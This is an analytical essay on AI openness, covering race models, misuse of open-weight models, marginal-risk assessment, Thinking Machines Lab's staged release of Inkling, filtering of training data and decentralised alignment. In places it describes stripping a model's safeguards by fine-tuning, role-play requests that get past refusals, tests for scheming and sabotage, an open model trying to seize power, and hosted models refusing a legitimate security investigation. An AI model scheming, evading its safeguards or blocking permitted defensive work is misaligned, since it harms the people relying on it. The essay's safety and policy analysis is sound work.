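Much therefore depends on whether openness speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the race. Bostrom suspects that it will not, because safety work is likely to be fairly open anyway and so has less to gain from further openness. This was easier to believe in 2017 than it is now. Strauss and colleagues found little in company papers on the risks of products in use, so there may be more unpublished safety knowledge than Bostrom assumed, and sharing it would do more good than he expected.

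The argument also assumes that a leader would use its extra months for safety. A longer lead makes it easier for a company to be cautious, but the company might instead use the time to get further ahead, or launch early to earn revenue.

Bostrom adds that the harm from openness depends on its timing. If the dangerous stage is far off, a result published today will have spread by then anyway, so publishing it does little to make the final race closer. A lab could therefore start open and close later, although outsiders would then have no reason to rely on its promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. The case for publishing weakens as the dangerous stage gets nearer.

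### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how racing could make AI less safe. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so being more careful slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

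A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, teams do not care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, the point where no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs.

First, suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that there are n teams. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε becomes more likely to win by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it expects to gain εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

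s = μ / (en)

or, if that comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. They become less careful as rivals multiply or enmity grows. They become more careful as μ rises, because differences in capability then matter more and cutting corners gains them less.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins. It chooses s = Δ / e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team, because this makes it just fast enough that the second team gives up trying to overtake it.

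The table gives the chance of disaster according to these formulas for invented values, with μ set at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team that discovers it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader takes more risks when it sees a rival close behind. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams were close to the first case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. In 2026 the third case seems closer, since developers publish benchmark scores and can test one another's products. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, compared Inkling with eight other models on the day of its release.

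"Information" here means knowledge of how capable the teams are, so the result is not directly about publishing research methods. Shared methods might bring more teams into the race, which would usually increase the danger. They would probably also reduce the leader's advantage, and Bostrom argues that a smaller lead means less safety. In the model, with e at 1, a leader whose Δ falls from 0.4 to 0.2 also cuts its safety level from 0.4 to 0.2.

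But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing discoveries can build trust and so reduce enmity. If enmity (e) fell from 1 to 0.5 while the leader's advantage (Δ) fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4. Publishing could therefore make a race more or less dangerous, depending on whether it reduces enmity or the leader's advantage by a larger proportion. Nobody has measured either effect among AI companies.

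The model leaves out the main benefit that supporters of open science expect, which is that teams could use each other's safety research. In the model, safety always slows a team down by the same amount, but a published method that reduced this delay would change the trade-off between safety and speed for every team. The model helps show how openness could backfire, but not whether it does so overall.

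### Attackers and defenders

Publication can also help people who intend harm. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when a published result helps attackers more than defenders. They consider only deliberate misuse and set aside the other benefits of science, so a result that favours attackers might still be worth publishing.

How much published research helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it gain the most. A scientific insight mainly helps capable groups, while code and finished tools also help people with less skill. How much research helps defenders depends on the same factors, as well as on whether a good defence exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

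AI researchers often appeal to computer security's strong tradition of publishing flaws, but Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison is misleading. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users through automatic updates. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. Publication therefore usually favours defenders, provided the software's maker gets some warning.

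Many misuses of AI exploit human habits rather than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can change. Software might detect the fake voice, but someone would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. Attackers can also use a published detector to improve their fakes. In experiments with Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, once a detector had removed the articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector was retrained on many new examples.

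Defenders may also need published research less. Large technology companies that defend their own platforms employ many AI researchers, who could often have made the same discoveries themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

Their argument is most convincing for research with an obvious harmful use, such as voice imitation. It is harder to apply to a general advance in training, which could eventually improve both fraud and fraud detection. Bostrom observes that most basic AI research is this general, so a lab cannot easily predict who will benefit from a paper.

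### Publishing some results and holding back others

A lab could publish research that makes AI safer and hold back research that mainly makes it more powerful. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which parts of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that even people who work on AI safety disagreed about the right level of openness.

Bostrom thinks sharing safety techniques and analyses of risk is clearly good, as long as it does not reveal too much else. He also favours openness about a lab's goals and how it is run, which could reassure rivals and reduce the pressure to race. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers put extra work into defensive tools and release them first. These proposals would keep much of the benefit of outside checking while giving less help to rivals and attackers.

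Many results that make AI safer can also speed up its development or help people misuse it. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which intensified the race to develop AI. The recipe for a filter that removes dangerous biology from training data could help someone collect that material. A method that makes a model obey instructions more reliably also makes it obey a criminal's instructions more reliably.

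Thinking Machines Lab's publications show why it can be hard to publish only safety research. Its research blog, *Connectionism*, carried four posts in September and October 2025, all on ways to train or run models. One, by Horace He, is about getting a model to give the same output each time it receives the same input. This helps researchers repeat a safety experiment exactly, but it can also help a company train a stronger model.

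Openness about what AI systems can do poses a similar dilemma. Bostrom argues that it gives governments and the public time to prepare for new abilities, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks. A lab could tell only a regulator what its systems can do, though the public would then have to trust both the lab and the regulator.

Each lab would also have to judge its own work. A company could call a valuable trade secret too dangerous to publish, and outsiders would find it hard to object without seeing it. Even honest researchers can reason badly about a single paper. They may think withholding it is pointless because a rival will soon publish the same result, and the rival may think the same. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. But this requires a shared rule,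 and a lab that follows it alone may lose credit for a discovery that gets published anyway.

Labs could share the hardest cases with a limited group, such as safety researchers at other companies and universities. Shevlane and Dafoe mention circulating some knowledge and tools only among scientists, which would allow some checking without giving the result to everyone. However, the group would probably be mostly established researchers the lab already knew. In the studies of mice and Bell's patents, newcomers did most of the extra work.

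## Open weights, misuse and staged release

Anyone with powerful enough computers can run a released model straight away, whereas a research paper helps only people who can build on it. The main objection to open weights is that some people will use the model to do harm, and its developer will be unable to stop them.

Once a model has been downloaded, its developer cannot recall the copies or see who removes their safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can publish its altered version for ordinary users to download, so only one group has to do the technical work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already holds thousands of these altered versions.

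The largest models are harder to misuse because few people can run them. According to Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling needs at least eight Nvidia B300 chips, or at least four for a compressed version. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the danger from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. People without the hardware can still pay a company that hosts open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) suggests that developers could work with these hosts to detect misuse, but this would not affect anyone who runs a private copy.

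### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that developers should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what criminals can already do with search engines, hacking tools and other AI models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes that an earlier policy brief had recommended this approach, but Kapoor and colleagues turned it into a method.

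Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst first names the threat and who might carry it out, then describes how serious it is without open models, and then what defences already exist. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of what open models add to the threat, asks how easily society could defend itself against that addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

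They also applied the method to two threats. In early 2024, they judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. But they judged that the models added a lot to the risk of fake sexual images of real people, because the models made such images much easier to produce and could run on a laptop or phone, and users could easily bypass any guardrails.

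The first of these judgements is out of date because models have since become much better at hacking. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

Small changes in assumptions can reverse the conclusion of even a careful estimate of marginal risk. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 attacks succeed today, and a new open-weight model would help attackers raise this to 22. Defenders also use the model and stop a tenth of the attacks that would have succeeded. That leaves 19.8, so the release makes people slightly safer. If the model instead raised successes to 23, the same defense would leave 20.7, and the release would do harm. It would also do harm if defenders stopped only a twentieth of the 22, leaving 20.9.

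If a release raises the number of successful attacks by a fraction g, defenders have to stop a fraction g / (1 + g) of the new total to bring it back to its earlier level. In the example, g is 0.1, so they have to stop about 9.1 per cent. No developer can predict either side's gains this precisely.

The calculation also assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. If an easier tool led to another 100 attacks with the same rate of success, about 21.8 would succeed even after defenders stopped a tenth. And it counts all attacks equally, although one engineered epidemic would do more harm than thousands of stolen passwords.

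The verdict on open release also depends on what it is compared with. If the developer kept the weights private and let only vetted defenders use the model, those defenders might stop two of the original 20 successes, leaving 18. Open release would then be better than no release but worse than restricted access. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this comparison, though they warn against assuming that a hosted model's safeguards work. They also acknowledge that their method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness or cover unforeseen threats.

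### How Thinking Machines Lab assessed Inkling

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines explains its decision to release Inkling. The company asks whether the model is safe, even after someone has removed its guardrails, and whether the world is ready for it. Being ready means that people can patch systems early, catch attacks in progress and use AI to strengthen their defences.

To answer the first question, the company ran its own tests on Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small. The tests covered what the models knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply this knowledge in realistic settings. The company also tested how the models responded to direct requests for harmful content and to attempts to misuse their tools. Other tests paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and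 in text, images and audio. Both models performed much like other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's model spec, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to get the model's help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme, sabotage its work or recognise that it was being tested. Those testing Inkling's abilities found none that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models, and those testing its safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker.

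The company then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. These versions were still comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk those models already posed.

The fine-tuning study was the most important of these tests, because a serious attacker would use an altered model. But it may not have found the worst case, because the company trained its models to stop refusing, and a well-resourced attacker could also train them to be better at the harmful task. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI ran a test closer to this before it released gpt-oss, fine-tuning the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions. Outsiders also have to take Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion largely on trust, since neither its post nor Inkling's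 model card gives scores for the tests on weapons and hacking.

According to its model card, Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are phrased indirectly or presented as role-play. The card advises developers who build on Inkling to add filters to catch these requests. This is good advice for a company that runs a chatbot, but it doesn't prevent misuse by criminals, who would leave the filters out.

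The post gives much less evidence on the second question, whether the world was ready. It mainly argues that defenders already had to deal with open-weight models at least as strong as Inkling, so the answer, like the answer to the first question, depends on how Inkling compares with those models.

### A baseline that moves

Inkling could pass this test because stronger open-weight models already existed. A lab releasing the strongest open-weight model can't make that argument, because its release would give people capabilities they couldn't previously use without monitoring. Comparing the model with a stronger closed one helps less, because the closed model's developer can watch for misuse and block accounts. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

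Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave Thinking Machines Lab's next model a score of 31 on a broad index of abilities, 18 points above Inkling-Small. That would make it the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released. But an attacker has no reason to care which country a model comes from, and Moonshot AI had released the weights of a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the day before. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab could still compare its model with stronger open-weight models already available, but that comparison was already close to useless for Moonshot AI.

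The test has another weakness, which affects labs well behind the leader. Özcan and colleagues call comparison with existing models "a moving target". OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than other models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Once a careless developer releases a dangerous model, every other developer can say that its own model adds little risk, so the least careful lab can end up setting the standard for all of them.

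A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem. Tse and colleagues recommend setting it lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, since a hosted model's developer can still act after release. They sort models into three zones. Developers can release the weights of green-zone models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge a model by what a capable attacker could get it to do through fine-tuning, and to check from time to time whether small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

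But Tse and colleagues leave the sorting largely to developers' overall judgement of the model, its likely misusers and society's defences, so two companies using the same framework could put the same model in different zones. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), an earlier report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights. One company could release a model with hardly any testing even if another considered it too dangerous to open.

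### Staged release

Staged release lets a developer gather evidence about a model while it can still decide not to release the weights. Under Thinking Machines' plan, vetted defenders first use a hosted model to find and patch weaknesses in their systems, and some also fine-tune it to build defensive tools. Vetted safety researchers can study its internal workings, and the public gets monitored access. The company releases the weights last, and only if the evidence supports doing so.

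Hosted fine-tuning is a step between a chat application and open weights. It gives people more scope for misuse than a chat application does, but the provider can still monitor them and cut off access. Thinking Machines Lab says this kind of access captures most of the benefits of openness. The lab also sells it through Tinker, so it has both commercial and safety reasons to keep a model at this stage for a while.

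Z.AI took a similar approach with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work there. The company cited the risk of misuse. It let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access through its API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Thinking Machines Lab launched Inkling 2 Small on Tinker on 5 November 2026 with its weights closed. It planned to release them the following week, once outside testers had finished. The wait for Inkling-Small had been about twice as long, though that model was much less capable. The company previewed it on 15 July, when Axios reported that the weights would follow after testing, and released the weights on 30 July with *Introducing Inkling-Small* (Thinking Machines, 2026).

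A week is probably enough time for testers to finish work they have already started, and for customers to notice common faults. ChatGPT's roughly 500 million users exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy in about three days, but Tinker is a specialist service for developers. If its customers had 5,000 sessions with Inkling 2 Small in the week, and a serious fault appeared in one session in 10,000 (both figures are invented), the chance of seeing the fault even once would be about 39 per cent.

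A week of hosted use provides even less evidence about deliberate misuse. A criminal who knows that the weights will be released in a week has good reason to wait for them, because the company can monitor what people do on Tinker. One would therefore expect a week without incidents even if criminals planned to misuse the model.

Defenders also gain little from it. A software company that used the hosted model to find a flaw in its product would still have to write a fix, test it and get customers to install it, which could easily take longer than a week. Thinking Machines Lab points out that stages have to move quickly, because models improve so fast that lessons about defence soon go out of date, but it also has to give defenders enough time to use what they learn.

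The company could still have kept the weights closed if its testers had found something alarming on the fifth day, which is the main advantage of waiting. But it announced the planned release before they had finished. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* does not specify what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, and defers the conditions for stopping to a later framework. Without those conditions, outsiders can't tell what result would have prevented the release.

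### Whether wide access favours defenders

Supporters of open weights often argue that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. On 24 July 2026, a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face made this case in the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, but Anthropic did not.

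The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of released weights, and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks, and that open weights would let many teams look for vulnerabilities and fix them. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because criminals can break into closed systems too, and outsiders may not be able to tell when one fails.

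Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open-weight models, and said that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access to AI and give customers more control. But he did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

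His main example was biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. A defence would take years, even if all went as well as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. In the invented example of 1,000 attacks, defenders broke even by stopping about a tenth of successful attacks in the same period. If they can stop almost none for several years, the extra attacks succeed.

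The signatories' argument is much stronger for software, where a quick update can often remove the flaw, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted. Both sides could therefore be right, since the letter's argument about defenders mostly concerned cybersecurity and Amodei was most worried about biology. But a general-purpose model may be able to help in both fields, and a developer can't release its weights for only one purpose.

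Amodei wanted to settle such questions with mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Those tests would settle only part of the disagreement, because they can show whether a model would help someone make a weapon but not how quickly hospitals would respond or how many defenders would use the model.

Both sides also had money at stake. Axios points out that Nvidia profits from any model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models, whose prices could fall if good open ones were widely available. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells fine-tuning of open models, was a founding member of an alliance for open AI security that Nvidia launched on the same day as Amodei's reply. OpenAI's and Google's decisions to sign are harder to explain by financial interest, because both sell mostly closed models.

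### Hugging Face's experience

Hugging Face had recently given the signatories an example. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company sought to use AI to analyse its logs while investigating an intrusion. It first tried hosted models, which refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own computers, which also kept confidential data in-house.

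The case shows that a hosted model's safeguards can hinder legitimate defenders when they need to act quickly. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how many defenders have the staff and hardware to run a large model themselves. Hugging Face has an interest in the subject because its business is sharing models, but its conclusions were careful. It advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own computers, and said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

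Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, saying systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated. He said a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

Companies that host models could solve part of the problem by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. In the invented example, 18 attacks succeeded when vetted defenders had hosted access. If refusals made that access half as useful, 19 would succeed, still fewer than the 19.8 after an open release. But the comparison assumes that no attacker gets past the vetting, and defenders would still have to send their confidential data to another company.

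Hugging Face also managed without the most capable model available. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Hugging Face's experience is therefore a good reason to keep capable open models available to defenders, but a much weaker reason to release the weights of the most powerful ones.

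### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

The choice would be easier if a lab could release a model that was useful for ordinary work but never learned the most dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in 2025 by filtering material on biological weapons out of the training data. Tse and colleagues conclude from this and similar studies that models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning much better than models with safeguards added after training, and do just as well on unrelated tasks. They consider filtering one of the most durable defences for open weights.

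Methods for removing knowledge from a trained model have done worse. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that these methods tend to hide the knowledge instead, and that a small amount of further training on unrelated material can bring it back.

Thinking Machines hypothesizes that filtering works in biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as which conditions and materials produce a given result. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily work them out by reasoning. If so, a developer could remove the documents without making the model worse at other things.

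The hypothesis also suggests that filtering will fail against cyberattacks. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and correcting one. A lab could remove documents about hacking from the training data, but it could hardly remove programming, because customers pay for coding ability. Filtering therefore looks more promising for biological weapons, although cyberattacks have been the more immediate concern in 2026.

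Filtering has limits in biology too. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool or a collection of documents. Thinking Machines Lab adds that a more capable model might work out what the filter removed, and that there may be no clear line between dangerous and ordinary science. Researchers also don't yet know which documents give a model which abilities, which may help explain why filtering did not work for gpt-oss.

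The company calls filtering training data an open research question and has not said that it used the method to make Inkling safe to release. In Inkling's model card, it says only that preparing the training data "may include" filtering for safety or other purposes. The case for releasing Inkling depended on its limited abilities, and filtering would matter more for a stronger successor.

### The gap between open and closed models

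Closed models usually reach a new level of ability first, which gives people some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the leading open-weight model, and was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

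The delay appears to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Moonshot AI has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may have narrowed the gap. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap grew between July and October.

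These comparisons include only models that people outside the labs could test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A closed lab may therefore learn of a dangerous ability well before anyone else, but the public gets earlier warning only if the lab discloses it.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that one danger of open-weight models is limited because they lag behind closed ones. He considers a future in which companies have made their closed models safe, but an open-weight model might try to take power from people. If the closed models were about six months ahead, they could warn people and help prepare a defence, and they would still be more capable than the open-weight model. The argument depends on companies learning to make their own models safe, which Alexander says nobody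 yet knows how to do.

Alexander expects AI to make criminals' attacks slightly worse before it makes them catastrophic, and he expects governments to react strongly to the first serious harm, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He therefore thinks people worried about open weights should make their predictions and wait, instead of using their political influence to seek a ban they would probably fail to get. He is neutral on open weights, and thinks their potential benefits are large enough to give supporters a chance to prove him wrong.

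The record in cybersecurity so far gives this some support. In April 2026 Anthropic let a small group of organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to strengthen their defences, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach that level. More than a month after its weights were released, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and wrote that an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have been more or less fine.

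Researchers then disclosed a series of critical software flaws in October. At the end of that month, Lambert mostly stood by his view, but he was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive work ahead. A few weeks is also a short time to judge by. Victims don't always know they have been attacked and may never learn which model the attacker used.

Six months of warning helps most against threats that people can prepare for in that time. Companies can patch a lot of software in six months, though they will miss some. If Amodei is right that a defence against an engineered virus would take years, the same warning would cover only a small part of the work. Alexander himself raises the strongest objection to waiting for a first, smaller disaster. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that AI may go from making them slightly deadlier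 to making them vastly deadlier without anyone attempting one in between.

Waiting is also riskier with open weights than with a hosted model, which a government could order a company to switch off. After a serious attack using an open model, the government could forbid companies to release stronger ones, but copies of the model the attackers used would still be on other people's computers.

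## Whether open and customizable models spread power

Someone with a private copy of a model can use it without the developer's permission. That makes criminal misuse hard to stop, but it also prevents a few companies from deciding alone how everyone's AI behaves. Thinking Machines' July 2026 essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human* bases its case for customisable models on this independence. It goes further than most defences of open weights, because the company wants people to train their own models as well as download existing ones.

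### The argument for owning a model

The company does not number its steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Much of the knowledge that work depends on is local, unwritten and always changing, so nobody can collect it all in one place.
2. People's values also differ, and a single standard can only average them.
3. If a few companies set the values of everyone's AI, control over those companies becomes a power worth capturing.
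4. The danger grows if AI does most valuable work by itself, because governments and companies then have less reason to care what people need.
5. A prompt changes only a model's surface, so people who want a model to hold their values have to train its weights.
6. People and organisations should therefore own models and train them for their own purposes.

Thinking Machines calls the result "decentralized alignment". Developers usually try to align a model by writing one specification and training the model to follow it. Here, each owner instead trains a model on their own values, and Thinking Machines hopes that good behaviour will emerge from many AIs that disagree, compete and learn from one another. It compares this to free speech and free markets, which let new ideas emerge instead of averaging what people want today.

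The company sells fine-tuning through Tinker and says openly that it benefits when customers make the most of what sets them apart. This commercial interest is a reason to look hard at the claim that people need to train a model, since a prompt might be enough, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that owning a model gives people real power.

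### Local knowledge

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among the people who use it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, later wrote about tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but can't fully put into words. A hospital might download an open-weight model to help its staff plan patients' care. An experienced nurse there knows which patients play down their pain and which families want to hear bad news together, information that a model trained elsewhere could not contain.

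Thinking Machines accepts that AI doesn't need such knowledge in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden. Most work is different, and the company is probably right that general models miss a lot of what makes a workplace run well. But this is a stronger reason to adapt a model than to own one. The hospital could give a hosted model its guidelines and access to its records. Tacit knowledge is also hard to write down for training, although a model might learn some of it from thousands of the nurse's past decisions.

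Nikola Jurkovic, an AI researcher, raised the serious objection that the essay rules out vastly superhuman AI by assumption. Hayek showed why no planner in a distant office, however clever, can run every shop. But a vastly superhuman AI could be present on every hospital ward at once, learning as a new nurse does, by watching and asking. It would not have to collect the knowledge in one place, and a single company could still control the AI.

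Even without such an AI, the hospital's success could weaken its staff. If the model learns what the nurse knows, the hospital keeps that knowledge when she leaves and has less reason to pay her to stay. Customisation would then have moved power to the hospital from both an AI company and the nurse.

### Competition and capture

Setting values in one place is dangerous. OpenAI made ChatGPT more sycophantic for a huge number of people with a single update to GPT-4o. This was a mistake, but someone who took control of such a company could make such a change on purpose.

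Customers can also protect themselves by switching to a rival. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can change models by editing one line. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rival companies took four-fifths of what it lost. Yet the ten largest models earned 88 per cent of the revenue in a typical week, so customers were still choosing from a short list. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch, whereas a hospital that has spent a year checking a model's advice would move more slowly.

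In *All Watched Over* (2026), a personal post on Windows on Theory, an AI safety researcher at OpenAI makes a case for decentralisation that holds up better against Jurkovic's objection. He expects AI to become far more intelligent than people, but still thinks that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence. His case relies on checks and balances, which are useful whether or not AI needs people's local knowledge. He also worries that power may concentrate by default, because computers became personal by getting smaller and cheaper, whereas the most capable AI systems keep getting larger and more expensive.

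### The intelligence curse

Thinking Machines bases its account of what happens when AI no longer needs people on *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money, through taxes and profits, and can threaten their hold on power, by voting or rebelling. If AI does nearly all the work, people stop earning them money. If AI also staffs armies and government offices, people become less of a threat. The "intelligence curse" is the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people.

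Drago and Laine base the idea on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty. A government funded by oil gains little tax revenue from better schools. They reply in the same way to people who expect jobs such as teaching to survive because parents want human teachers. Parents may well want them, they argue, but nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools.

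Drago and Laine's own examples show that the resource curse is not inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway has saved more than $300,000 of oil wealth per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study which found that countries that were already fairly democratic when they discovered oil avoided its political harm. Governments that don't need their people's work can neglect their people, but whether they do depends largely on politics.

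Drago and Laine propose three remedies: protecting the world against AI catastrophes, spreading AI to ordinary people, and strengthening democratic institutions. Thinking Machines concentrates on spreading AI. This could help while AI still makes workers more productive, since a nurse with a good model can do more and ask for higher pay. It would help much less once AI could do the whole job. Anyone can copy free weights, so having a copy would give the nurse no bargaining power. She would need a vote, or a share in something scarce, such as the hospital or the chips that run its models.

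The company's claims about knowledge and about the intelligence curse are also in tension. If employers will always need what their workers know, the curse will never fully develop. The curse is a real threat if AI can learn everything workers know, but then their knowledge no longer protects them. Thinking Machines can reply that the outcome depends on what developers build, and that it is building AI that works better with people involved. But Drago and Laine expect competition to hurt employers who keep people that AI could replace, so this approach will last only if AI that works with people performs at least as well as AI that works alone.

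### Values in the weights

The hospital could prompt a hosted model to put a dying patient's comfort ahead of a longer life when the patient has asked for that. Thinking Machines argues that such prompts change a model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits. It also argues that a model whose core behaviour could be changed by prompts would be easy to attack, because anyone who can type to it can try to change it. Only someone with access to training can change the weights, so the hospital could train its model to hold firm values that are harder to override with a prompt.

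The security argument is sound but limited, and Thinking Machines offers no experiment showing how much prompting leaves unchanged in a model. The GPT-4o episode fits its view, since OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions but still went back to the earlier version. But many of the hospital's wishes are simpler, such as always offering a second opinion, and a prompt may be enough for those.

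Fine-tuning also leaves much of a model unchanged. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that models in the same family resemble each other significantly. That finding isn't specifically about values, but the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives a reason to expect that values carry over too. When a developer shares neither data nor code, its decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

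Thinking Machines complains that closed labs train each flagship model on the outputs of the previous one, so each model inherits the preferences of the one before it. But Inkling was also trained using other models, including Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models. If preferences carry over this way, a hospital that adapts Inkling will start with the preferences of several companies it didn't choose.

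### What the hospital gains

If the hospital owned its model, it could keep patients' records on site, and no supplier could withdraw the model, raise its price or change its behaviour. Doctors could therefore keep using the version they had tested. If the hospital preferred to rent computers, it could choose among companies that run the same open models and compete on price.

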